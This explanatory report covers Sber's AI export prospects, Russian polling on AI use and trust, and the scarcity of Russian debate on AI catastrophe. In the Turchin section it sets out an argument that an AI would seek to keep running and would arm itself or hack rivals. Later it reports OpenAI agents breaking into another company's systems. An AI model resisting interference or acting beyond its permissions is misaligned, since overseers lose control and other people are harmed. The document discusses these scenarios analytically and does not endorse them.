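Vedyakhin's sales argument, that Sber is cheaper than the best foreign systems, works when the competitor is OpenAI but not when it is Alibaba or DeepSeek. Governments can download their models for free, and on several tests those models are better than GigaChat. Alibaba lists Kazakh among the 119 languages that its Qwen3 models support. Sber describes its customers as countries that want AI in their own languages without paying to train it from scratch. Singapore is such a country, and in November 2025 its state programme, AI Singapore, based a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages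 on Qwen, although earlier versions had used American models.

Sber can still sell its engineers' labour. A free model does not come with people to install it, connect it to a ministry's records and repair it, and many poorer countries have few people who can. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* describes GigaChat as a niche product mainly for the domestic, largely state, market. That is a fair account of its reach, but Sber could export the experience it has gained doing this work for the Russian state. However, its engineers could do the same work with Qwen, and a careful customer might ask them to use it instead of GigaChat.

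## What do Russians think of AI?

Most Russians who have an opinion about AI are mildly in favour of it. They worry about it less than Americans do, but they do not want it to make important decisions for them. It is less clear how many Russians use AI, because surveys since late 2024 have put the share anywhere from 17 to 63 per cent.

Most of the figures come from VTsIOM, the state-owned pollster. The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, has asked about AI less often. A few banks, universities and companies that measure internet audiences have published figures too.

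### Counting the users

| Who measured | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTsIOM | November 2024 | Any AI in daily life, including voice assistants | 63% |
| Levada | March 2025 | "Artificial intelligence, ChatGPT, neural networks, etc." | 17% |
| VTsIOM | September 2025 | AI at least once in the past year | 51% |
| Mediascope | October 2025 | An AI service at least once that month | 26% |
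| Sber and Rambler | November 2025 | AI in daily life, regularly or occasionally | About 25% |
| VTsIOM | May 2026 | AI every day | About 50% |

These figures do not form a trend, because each survey counted something different. TASS's *Poll reveals majority of Russians use AI in their daily lives* reported VTsIOM's figure of 63 per cent, which includes people who talk to a voice assistant or search with a photo. Only 31 per cent said they typed questions into ChatGPT or another neural network.

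Levada got a much lower figure four months later, when its interviewers visited 1,615 adults at home. In Levada Center's *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025), 6 per cent used AI regularly and 11 per cent sometimes. Another 43 per cent knew they could use it but did not, and 41 per cent were hearing of it for the first time. VTsIOM had found that 75 per cent of Russians had heard of AI by January 2020, according to Russian Life's *Do Russians Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2020), so the 41 per cent in Levada's survey probably meant that they had not known ordinary people could use it.

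About a quarter of Russians were probably using AI services at least occasionally by the end of 2025. Mediascope, which measures internet audiences rather than polling people, found that AI services reached 26 per cent of the population in October 2025 but only 5 per cent on an average day, according to www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025). TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* reports a similar total from a poll by Sber and the media company Rambler. Sber sells AI and would presumably have preferred a higher figure, so its modest result is believable.

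*Love, Faith, and Power* (www1.ru, 2026) claims that half of Russians use AI every day. This is much harder to believe, because daily use would have had to grow tenfold in seven months. VTsIOM was repeating questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that asks people how often they think they "interact" with AI. Someone can interact with AI by following a satnav or watching a film that a streaming service recommended. Most likely, "interact" became "use" somewhere between the questionnaire and the news report.

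AI use varies far more with age than with education. Levada found that 38 per cent of people under 24 used AI, while 95 per cent of those aged 55 and over did not. Among graduates, 20 per cent used it, hardly above the average. Mediascope found the same generational gap, with 52 per cent of teenagers and 9 per cent of people over 65 using an AI service in a month. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) reports the opposite, with 81 per cent of people over 34 using AI and 41 per cent of those under 35. TASS almost certainly swapped the two groups, since the same article describes young people as the most active users.

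AI users in Levada's survey mainly used it for work (31 per cent) and study (29 per cent). These percentages are based on about 275 people, so the finer breakdowns are unreliable. For example, Levada reports that 43 per cent of pensioners who use AI treat it as a search engine, but only 3 per cent of pensioners use it at all, probably fewer than twenty people in this sample.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

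Officials who worry about foreign models are right that many Russians use them. The surveys and the network data disagree about which one comes first:

| Service | VTsIOM, September 2025 | VTsIOM, internet users, December 2025 | Beeline, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27% | 38% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| YandexGPT or Alice AI | 23% | 18% | 67% |
| GigaChat | 15% | 21% | Not reported |

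*Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) presents data from Beeline, a mobile phone operator, as proof of Yandex's lead. But OpenAI does not serve Russia, so many people there reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that sends their traffic through another country. An operator can see that a customer has connected to a VPN but not which sites the customer then opens. Beeline would miss much of the traffic to ChatGPT, while it can easily see people using Alice AI. Beeline also estimated that only one Russian in nine used AI, less than half of Mediascope's figure.

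The surveys, on the other hand, may overstate ChatGPT's share. Levada's own question used "ChatGPT" almost as another word for AI, and some respondents probably say "ChatGPT" when they mean a Russian chatbot. ChatGPT's true share must lie between 7 and 38 per cent, which is too wide a range to be very useful. DeepSeek's share is clearer, because it needs no VPN and both kinds of data give it between a fifth and a third of users.

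A ban might do little to change this. A third of Russians were using VPNs in March 2025, according to Levada Center's *The conflict with Ukraine in April 2025* (2025). Opposition-minded people were more likely to use them, but about a third of respondents who approved of Putin's work presumably did too, since 65 per cent of that group did not. In March 2026, when up to 80 per cent of attempts to open Telegram in Russia failed, 49 per cent of Russians still read news channels there every week, only four points fewer than a year before, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026).

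In the December survey, 44 per cent of respondents said they would choose a Russian neural network and 22 per cent a foreign one, TASS reported, but respondents named ChatGPT more often than any other. Some of those who preferred a Russian network may be expressing a general loyalty to Russian goods. When VTsIOM asked about medicines in June 2026, 54 per cent preferred Russian ones, though only 20 per cent of that group gave support for domestic manufacturers as a reason (Smak, Karpova and colleagues, 2026, in VTsIOM's digest *Opinion Monitoring*).

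How people use chatbots also matters to Putin's argument that foreign models quietly pass on values. In VTsIOM's September survey, 63 per cent looked for information and 14 per cent of users wanted conversation or emotional support. The second group is small, but a model's values would probably influence it most. In the Sber poll, 75 per cent said they treated AI's recommendations as advice that might be wrong, though this does not prove that they check it.

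### More knowledge, no more trust

VTsIOM repeated two of its questions in 2022 and 2024, and these can fairly go side by side:

| VTsIOM's respondents | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could explain what AI is | 36% | 50% |
| Trusted AI | About the same as in 2024 | 52% |
| Did not trust AI | 32% | 38% |

The figures on knowledge come from HSE University's *ANR-Lab researcher Anna Kartasheva made a comment on RBC (РБК)*, and the figures on trust come from TASS's *Over half of Russians trust AI technologies, survey shows*. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and many more people learned what AI was, but trust did not rise. Distrust rose by six points, so the number of undecided people must have fallen, with a net shift towards distrust. This is awkward for a government that wants 80 per cent of citizens to trust AI by 2030.

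Earlier and foreign results do not belong in the table. In January 2020 VTsIOM reported that 29 per cent of Russians could define AI, but defining a term is harder than saying one could explain it. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, found that 72 per cent of people in China and 32 per cent in the United States trusted AI in 2025, but VTsIOM did not ask the same question.

Young Russians are much more likely than average to trust AI. In the November 2024 survey, 79 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 trusted it, according to www1.ru's *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State* (2025). Those who trusted AI said mainly that it could take over life-threatening jobs (34 per cent), made life and work easier (33 per cent) and was objective (32 per cent). Putin contradicts the last of these reasons when he says that models carry their makers' values.

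Trust also depends on the task. A month earlier VTsIOM had asked 1,600 people how much they trusted AI in different fields. In that survey, 44 per cent had a high level of trust in virtual assistants, but only 19 per cent had that much trust in AI for military affairs and 18 per cent for security, two fields in which the state is keenest to use it. TASS's *To trust or not to trust* opened with the 44 per cent figure as though it applied to AI in general.

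Russians' firmest view of AI is that people should make the final decisions. In August 2021 HSE University asked 2,007 adults in 43 regions whether a person or an AI system should make final decisions on civil matters in future. It gave examples such as public service and tax websites, and 85 per cent chose a person. Young people and those with high incomes were more willing to leave such decisions to AI. In VTsIOM's May 2026 survey, 59 per cent opposed any role for AI in governing the country, 73 per cent did not want it to give advice on faith, and 77 per cent did not want it involved in matters of love.

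### What they are afraid of

Most Russians fear that AI will make people less capable. In the May 2026 survey, 78 per cent saw a risk that people would stop doing things for themselves. In April 2023, respondents to the Public Opinion Foundation, another large Russian pollster, named "mental decline", unemployment, dependence on AI and life-threatening errors as dangers.

Surveys suggest that only a minority of Russians worry about losing their jobs to AI. In 2020, 68 per cent did not believe AI would take their jobs. In February 2026 the state-controlled bank VTB surveyed 1,500 adults in towns of more than 100,000 people. A quarter feared AI would replace them, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026), but only 7 per cent had come across a real case. Because the questions differed, the two results do not show whether the fear has grown. Russia's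 shortage of workers may help to keep it down, since people who lose a job can usually find another.

Levashov and Grebnyak (2024), in *Expension of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey by their institute at the Russian Academy of Sciences. By June 2024, fear of unemployment had given way to fear of swindlers, misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). Russians already have a lot of experience with telephone fraud, so this may be a familiar danger in a new form.

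VTsIOM asked the 38 per cent who distrusted AI in November 2024 to explain why:

| Reason | Share of those who distrust AI | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and errors | 28% | About 11% |
| AI getting out of human control | 26% | About 10% |
| Use for malicious purposes | 23% | About 9% |

One in ten Russians named loss of control as a reason for distrusting AI. It is unclear whether they meant AI taking over or a malfunction, such as a driverless car failing to brake. A Moscow State University study also found some fear of a "rise of the machines", along with fear of fraud and unemployment, according to www1.ru's *MSU finds out how Russians feel about artificial intelligence* (2025).

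No Russian pollster seems to have asked whether AI could wipe out humanity or take power from it. American pollsters have asked the public about human extinction since 2023. The nearest Russian equivalent is the Public Opinion Foundation's survey, in which 33 per cent expected the spread of neural networks to have bad consequences for humanity and 29 per cent expected good ones. Among people over 60, 40 per cent expected bad consequences. The dangers people named were everyday ones, although Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023) makes the survey sound like a poll about survival. Russian experts have not pressed the subject of human survival on the public, so a pollster would have had little reason to think of asking about it.

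These reports do not list state surveillance among the main dangers, though some people were concerned about the security of their data. When VTsIOM asked in 2024 where AI is used, 81 per cent named video surveillance, more than any other field. Russians evidently know about the cameras, but they may not mind them, or VTsIOM may not have offered surveillance as an answer when it asked about dangers, or people may prefer not to complain about it to a state-owned pollster.

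### The same questions in America

In May 2026 VTsIOM asked 1,600 Russians the same questions as Pew, so the results can be compared directly. The table combines figures from TASS and www1.ru, and adds one from an earlier pair of surveys on medicine.

| Answer | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Worried by AI in daily life | 25% | 50% |
| Worried and excited in equal measure | 47% | About 37% |
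| AI's risks are very high | 15% | 25% |
| AI should play a big role in detecting financial crime | 61% | 35% |
| AI should play no role in choosing jurors | 38% | 47% |
| AI should play no role in governing | 59% | 60% |
| AI should play no role in religion | 73% | 73% |
| People may lose skills | 78% | 82% |
| Uncomfortable if a doctor relied on AI | 49% | 60% |

Russians are half as likely to be worried about AI, but they want almost the same limits on it in government and religion. The two countries differ most over using AI to catch criminals. The question about jurors is less informative, because juries hear only a small share of Russian criminal cases and most people have never had to think about them.

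The surveys used identical wording but differed in timing and method. Pew asked its main set of questions in June 2025, almost a year before VTsIOM did. Most of Pew's respondents answer online, whereas VTsIOM usually telephones, and people tend to give more positive answers when they speak to an interviewer. This could explain a few points of the 25-point difference in worry, but hardly all of it. It also cannot explain why the gap disappears on religion and government. Favourable news coverage in Russia is a possible cause, but no survey has tested whether people who see more of it worry less. On medicine, bizon.ru reports that 40 per cent of Russians and 39 per cent of Americans would be comfortable with a doctor who relied on AI. More Americans were uncomfortable only because fewer of them were undecided.

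### Can Russians speak freely to pollsters?

VTsIOM began in the last years of the Soviet Union, and the sociologist Yuri Levada led it until 2003, when the state replaced its management. He and his colleagues left and founded what became the Levada Center. The justice ministry declared the Levada Center a "foreign agent" in 2016, a status that obliges it to label everything it publishes and makes some organisations unwilling to deal with it. In the Levada Center's *Visions of the future*, half of respondents said the "foreign agent" label did not change their attitude to those who bear it, but the sample would not have included people who refuse to talk to a "foreign agent".

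Neither pollster can rule out that people hide their views. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tried to measure this in *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), using a list experiment with 3,000 Russians soon after the invasion. One group saw a list of harmless statements, and another saw the same list plus a statement of support for the war. Both groups said only how many statements they agreed with, so the difference between their averages estimates support for the war without anyone having to reveal their own position. Support was 71 per cent when people were asked directly and 61 per cent in the list experiment.

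The ten-point distortion on the most dangerous subject in the country is probably near the upper limit for AI, where a wrong answer carries little risk. People also criticise the state over technology when asked. Levada Center's *Problems with mobile Internet and blocking of foreign messengers* (2025) shows respondents almost equally divided over the blocking of calls on foreign messengers. In 2026, 56 per cent of Russians told Gallup, an American pollster, that their standard of living was getting worse, the first time in two decades that a majority had said so. ChatGPT came first in a survey by a state pollster, which would not have happened if many people were afraid to admit to using a foreign service.

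People are most likely to misreport their views when a question about AI is also about loyalty. Some of the 44 per cent who said they would choose a Russian model may have thought it was the expected answer, as may some of those who told VTsIOM that the government should support AI. Questions about errors, homework or cooking robots have no expected answer, and there is no good reason to think people lie about them.

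Poor reporting and loose definitions have distorted the figures more than respondents' fear has. The share of people who use AI can change by tens of percentage points depending on whether voice assistants count as AI, while VTsIOM puts its sampling error at 2.5 to 3.1 points. VTsIOM's digest warns that question wording can add to the error, but journalists leave this out.

State ownership probably has more effect on which questions VTsIOM asks and how it presents the answers. In December 2025 it reported that 66 per cent of Russians considered the year politically "stable and successful", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). This doesn't contradict Gallup, because people can consider politics stable while getting poorer, but a government would prefer VTsIOM's result. On AI, VTsIOM has asked whether people prefer Russian models. No pollster seems to have asked whether the state should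 check a model's values or forbid companies to use foreign models, though the July 2026 law provides for both. The closest evidence is a Levada Center finding that about half of Russians accept the idea of censoring the internet, citing dangerous content, while a third oppose it.

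## Why is there little Russian debate on AI catastrophe?

Russians can read plenty about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. But Russia lacks a sustained debate about it among the people who build AI or make policy. Isolation from foreign researchers and from the most advanced models probably explains this better than censorship or the Russian language.

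### How scarce is it?

Books are not scarce. Four of the best-known ones on the subject came out in Russian about two years after the English original:

| Book | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| James Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | 2015 |
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2016 |
| Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | 2019 |
| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 2021 |

Open letters are a less reliable guide to Russian opinion. More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 call by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but nobody seems to have published a count of signatories living in Russia. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included professors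 at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever was born in the Soviet city of Gorky but left as a child, so counting Russian names would not measure opinion in Russia. Researchers in Russia who agreed with either text also had good reason not to sign an American statement in 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine.

Russia is also missing from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence first published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including China, Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine, named experts to advise its writers. Russia's absence reflects diplomacy as much as its level of interest, because the project grew out of the Bletchley summit, which Russia did not attend.

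The lack of debate is clearest in research, where no Russian group seems to publish regularly on how people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. The Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has a centre for "trusted" AI that studies poisoned training data and ways to fool a model. In 2024 the institute helped to found a consortium on AI security with the state's Academy of Cryptography, whose president is Alexander Shoitov, the deputy digital minister who wants AI to censor both questions and answers. T-Bank's researchers publish on "alignment", but by this they mean training a model to give answers that people prefer.

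### Alexey Turchin and the AI that arms itself

Alexey Turchin, who worked for a life-extension foundation in Moscow, is probably the Russian best known for writing about human extinction. *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008) surveys the ways humanity could die out in this century. The English edition came out through Lulu, a self-publishing service. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a leading centre for such research, listed it among its publications.

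Turchin has written much of his academic work on AI in English with David Denkenberger, an American engineer. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a six-colour scale for global risks, with each colour representing a level of effort at prevention. Although no language model at the time could reliably write a coherent page, they put AI at red, above full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology (orange), natural pandemics and global warming (yellow) and asteroids (green).

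*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts the dangers by how powerful the AI is, because a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level. Turchin has also considered an AI that already runs the world and looks after everyone. Such an AI might halt when it meets a philosophical problem it cannot solve, which would be disastrous for the people who depend on it.

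Their argument about war bears most directly on Russian policy. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, maintain that an AI could seek military power even if nobody designed it for war:

1. An AI with almost any large goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this point in 2008.
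2. Rivals could stop it, including other AI systems and the states or companies behind them.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire the means to defeat those rivals or to bargain with them from strength. The means could be weapons or hacking.
4. A benevolent AI has the same reason, because a rival with worse goals might harm the people it wants to help.
5. How strong the pressure is depends on how fast the AI improves and how many rivals it has.
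6. Armed forces want powerful AI too, so the system's own drive and national defence programmes will merge. An AI that grows up in a military setting may improve faster, but its values will be distorted.

The results could include a nuclear strike on a rival AI, blackmail with the threat of a global catastrophe, or a war between two AIs.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which assumes a system that plans far ahead and cares enough about the outcome to resist interference. Developers might manage to train systems that accept being switched off. Such a system would not arm itself against its owners, but its owners could still arm it against other people. The fourth step is the most uncomfortable because it means good intentions are no protection while there are dangerous rivals.

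Putin's 2017 claim that the leader in AI will rule the world looks dangerous for a reason he did not give. If governments believe it, each has a reason to stop whoever is ahead, and the leader has a reason to prepare for an attack.

Turchin's career shows that a Russian could study human extinction for years without official support. But his best-known papers were published abroad in a foreign language, and there is little sign that Russian policymakers adopted their ideas.

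### Translators and a club

Russian readers can find the main arguments about AI catastrophe for free in their own language. The volunteers who run LessWrong.ru, the Russian counterpart of an American forum where much of the debate took shape, have translated *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long survey by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The survey covers malicious use, races between developers, accidents caused by careless organisations, and AI that escapes human control.

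In Moscow, people with these interests met at Kocherga, a club that the programmer Vyacheslav Matyukhin founded in 2015. It offered lectures, games and training in clear thinking, and AI was one of many subjects.

The potential audience was larger than the club. In 2018 Mikhail Samin organised a campaign to print a Russian translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. The campaign raised more than 11 million roubles, a Russian crowdfunding record at the time. The book is about reasoning and hardly mentions AI, so its backers may not have shared Yudkowsky's fears, but it has led many people to his other work.

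### The sceptics

German Gref, the head of Sber, is the most influential Russian sceptic. In September 2026 he told a Sber conference that the next AI models would be declared to have human-level general intelligence, but there would be no "monster" to replace the human mind, according to V gorode N, a regional news site citing TASS. He was more interested in combining human thinking with AI, a breakthrough he expected between the 2030s and the 2040s.

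A month later Gref called current AI "a baby" and said its potential was limited because language models learn from existing human knowledge, Vesti reported. This argument is weak because AI has already produced original mathematical proofs. The comparison with a baby is not very reassuring either, since it implies that AI will become more capable. Gref seemed to partly accept this when he added that the speed of AI's development was one of the biggest challenges people face.

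Gref has a commercial reason to calm people down, so his most credible remark is one that could cost him sales. According to Prime, he said in September that AI agents had become more accurate over the past year but that it was too early to trust them with complex tasks.

The best-documented worry at Yandex is much narrower than AI catastrophe. In 2024, Alexander Krainov worried that a bad answer about the Donbas would get the company's assistant banned.

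Academic writers discuss a wider range of questions. Vladimir Smolin, of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, published a 16-page discussion of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in a philosophy journal in 2020. In Smolin's account, Tegmark accepts that nobody can predict the consequences of AI and offers gripping scenarios instead. The same year, Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov wrote about AI as "a problem of culture", with funding from the state's Russian Foundation for Basic Research. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI is unknown territory or a force under control. The Higher School of Economics has a special project, *AI singularity*, on the point at which technology surpasses human thinking.

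AI catastrophe is not a taboo subject in Russian universities, and the state has paid for some of the work on it. But most of the work comes from philosophers, social scientists and applied mathematicians. In America and Britain, the debate became hard to ignore when people who had built the leading models joined it, and nobody comparable seems to have joined it in Russia.

### What officials mean by danger

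Russian officials do talk about the dangers of AI, and more often in 2026 than before, but they usually don't mean a machine that nobody can stop.

Putin came close to discussing AI catastrophe at AI Journey in December 2020. According to an extract from the transcript in the magazine CCT, he said that AI carried risks, as nuclear energy does, and that people should think about them in advance and contain them. He said that machines would control people "to a significant degree" but that people must ultimately control the machines, and that AI would never replace human beings. When Sber's virtual assistant asked him at the same event whether AI could become president, he answered that nothing artificial has a heart, a soul or a conscience. That may be a good reason not to make AI president, but it doesn't address whether people could keep AI under control.

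At the Valdai Club on 1 October 2026, Putin talked about what people might do to each other with AI. He warned against introducing it without control into areas that matter for moral development, according to SecurityLab, a Russian news site on computer security. He said experts feared that AI could become another attempt to make everyone the same. He thought the resulting "digital totalitarianism" would be as dead-end, gloomy and inhuman as the totalitarian societies of the past. In that scenario somebody is still firmly in control of AI, and Putin objects to who that might be.

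Vedomosti ran another headline that same evening, in which Putin said technology was increasing the risk of universal destruction. The headline did not mention AI, and he may well have been thinking of nuclear weapons, which he also talked about that day.

At AI Journey on 26 November, he concentrated on crime and sabotage. According to Vesti, he said that AI can multiply people's mistakes and malicious acts as well as their abilities, and that incidents involving it had increased several-fold worldwide. He said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI, and that the state had to protect itself, critical infrastructure, businesses and citizens.

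In the same speech he said Russia should limit the powers of AI agents and decide what they must not do without a human, m24.ru reported. RBC summarised this as a call for human control over what agents do. This is a concern about loss of control, but on a small scale. An agent that deletes a hospital's records without permission is briefly outside its operators' control, but people can switch it off and restore the files.

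Patriarch Kirill went much further the same day, saying AI might decide that people were superfluous. According to Kommersant, he said that scientists who develop AI were already warning about it, and he called AI a more powerful force than nuclear energy. Vesti reported that he thought their fear had serious grounds. His remedy was entirely moral. He blamed unrestrained consumption and pleasure for destroying people's will and morality, and the radio station Govorit Moskva reported that he saw taming AI as a mission for Christians.

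| Who and when | What might go wrong | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, December 2020 | People fail to keep control of machines | Loss of control, in general terms |
| Putin, 1 October 2026 | Somebody's algorithms make everyone alike | Power of some people over others |
| Putin, 26 November 2026 | Criminals and enemies use AI in cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Putin, 26 November 2026 | Agents act without a human | Loss of control, on a small scale |
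| Putin, 26 November 2026 | Foreigners switch models off or spread their values through them | Foreign power |
| Patriarch Kirill, 26 November 2026 | AI decides that people are superfluous | Loss of control, possibly final |

The only speaker in the table who describes an AI catastrophe is a clergyman. He can speak frankly because he isn't selling a model or trying to meet targets, but he also offers no technical proposal that engineers could evaluate.

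State-backed news sites have used equally dramatic language about a smaller danger. Life.ru ran the headline *«Армия агентов»: IT-эксперт спрогнозировал восстание машин против человечества* (2026), or "'Army of agents': IT expert forecasts machine uprising against humanity". The expert, Vladimir Zykov, had warned that an out-of-control AI could infect many devices and launch cyberattacks. RT's *IT-эксперт Зыков* (2026) reported the same warning that evening under a calmer headline. In November Izvestia published "The race of intellects", a column by the AI specialist Igor Pivovarov that was also about cyberattacks and how to defend against them.

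Officials also present the danger as a matter of personal character. In August 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the young must not "surrender" to AI but learn to manage it and use it to create new things, according to Vedomosti. This is good advice for students who rely on chatbots to write their essays, but their self-discipline would not help much if an advanced system ever resisted human control.

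### Suspicion of the American calls to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and Russian outlets covered this quite fully. After Anthropic called for this in June, BFM.ru's *Anthropic призвала замедлить развитие искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported the warning but added that some experts linked it to the company's preparations to go public.

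Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call in September, and state media reported it neutrally. RT's *Глава Anthropic призвал замедлить развитие возможностей моделей ИИ* (2026) gave his reason, that safety measures need time to keep up. A longer Vesti report, *Создатель нейросети Claude призвал замедлить развитие ИИ ради безопасности* (Миронов, 2026), said that Amodei had proposed a plan for audits and was alarmed by reports that OpenAI's agents had, on their own, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Its readers therefore learned about a real case of AI acting outside human control.

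The business press was more suspicious. Two days later Vedomosti asked why the calls were being made. Experts it cited argued that the market expected a bubble to burst and that companies were presenting this to investors as a safety problem. BFM.ru pointed out that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had started the race themselves. It also reported that China did not support a slowdown, because Beijing thought the United States wanted to hold back Chinese development.

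The two financial explanations do not fit together well. In June, experts suspected Anthropic of using its warning to attract investors, and in September they suspected the industry of preparing investors for bad news. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time, but neither shows whether the danger is real. The companies did start the race, but people who helped start it may also be well placed to see that it is dangerous.

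A slowdown by those leading in AI could help Russia, whose models are a year or more behind, so Russian commentators have a reason to welcome one, whatever they think of the motives behind it. But an agreement with audits could bind Russia too, and Americans would probably write many of its rules. Putin's objection to excessive bans at home suggests he would not favour a pause, though that objection may not extend to an international agreement.

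### Which causes are convincing?

China is a useful check on the proposed causes, because its government controls public speech and civic groups at least as tightly as Russia's does, yet the country has a visible debate on AI catastrophe. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Since that autumn, senior Chinese scientists have met Western ones regularly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed joint statements on dangers that no developer should risk. China's official AI safety framework, published in September 2024, mentions the possibility that AI will seek power and compete with humanity for control.

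| Proposed cause | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| One word for safety and security | *Bezopasnost* | *Anquan* |
| Priority of catching up | Yes | Yes |
| Legal risk for civic groups | High | High |
| Distance from the best models | A year or more | Some months |
| Emigration of specialists | Heavy in 2022 | Many leave, but a large community remains |
| Contact with foreign safety researchers | Little since 2022 | Regular |

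The word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security", but this ambiguity alone cannot explain the lack of debate, because the Chinese word *anquan* is ambiguous in the same way and China does have a debate. Russians also have other words for the danger. Zykov and the patriarch both spoke of AI getting out of control, and people understood them. The word may still affect which experts institutions consult. A Russian ministry that wants work on *bezopasnost* naturally turns to cryptographers and hacking specialists, who look for intruders rather than for a model with goals of its own.

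The priority of catching up explains the attitude of officials better than that of writers and academics. In its report on Putin's Valdai speech, SecurityLab recalled his April 2026 statement that regulation must not hold the technology back, and the economy ministry has complained that proposed controls slow research. Officials responsible for closing a gap have little to gain from publicising a reason to slow down. But China has been trying to catch up too, and its leaders have discussed catastrophic risks while refusing to stop.

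Legal risk falls mainly on organisations. In May 2015 the justice ministry declared the Dynasty Foundation a "foreign agent" because its founder, the Russian businessman Dmitry Zimin, funded it with money he kept abroad. Dynasty, which had helped publish popular science books in Russian, closed that summer. Anyone considering setting up an AI risk institute with a foreign grant would remember this case. The topic itself seems safe, however. No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted in Russia for warning that AI could destroy humanity, and state-funded sites publish such warnings.

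Foreign money once reached this community. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's survival, recommended a grant of 50,000 dollars for Kocherga. Since 2022, sanctions on Russian banks have made such payments difficult, and accepting them has become more dangerous. Emigration has also weakened the community. One Russian developer in nine had moved abroad by the end of 2022, and a community this small can lose its organisers very quickly. Matyukhin has since worked for an American research organisation, and Samin now campaigns on AI risk from outside Russia.

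Neither cause explains why the debate was small before the war. In 2021, when Russians could still travel and attend foreign conferences, the ethics code devoted two vague sentences to general AI. But the field was small everywhere then. It grew rapidly in other countries after the release of ChatGPT, nine months into the war. Russia was cut off just as new institutes, grants and training programmes were starting abroad, so the war probably prevented growth more than it destroyed an existing debate.

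Russia's distance from the most advanced models also matters. American companies saw worrying behaviour in their own systems, sometimes before releasing them, and some of their employees then warned the public. Gref said agents were not ready for complex tasks, based on what he had seen, and someone who sees an AI fail at long tasks is less likely to fear that it will take over. Russian researchers can study Chinese open-weight models, but they cannot examine the strongest American ones from the inside.

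Isolation is the most likely main cause of the shortage in Russia since 2022, with distance from the best models adding to it. The Czech Republic has no leading AI company, but a group at Charles University in Prague studies how people could keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. Its members can travel, accept foreign grants and work with colleagues at the big laboratories. Three countries are too few to separate the two causes with any confidence, particularly as Russia's isolation also slows its model development.

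Some Russians worry about losing control of AI, but no party or newspaper has campaigned on the issue. This lack of public demand could as easily be a result of the experts' silence as a reason for it.

If Russia has little debate on AI catastrophe partly because its systems lag behind the most advanced ones, the debate should grow as those systems improve. To write the limits on AI agents that Putin asked for, officials will have to decide which actions an agent may never take on its own, and they will need advice from engineers who have seen an agent do something it was not supposed to do.
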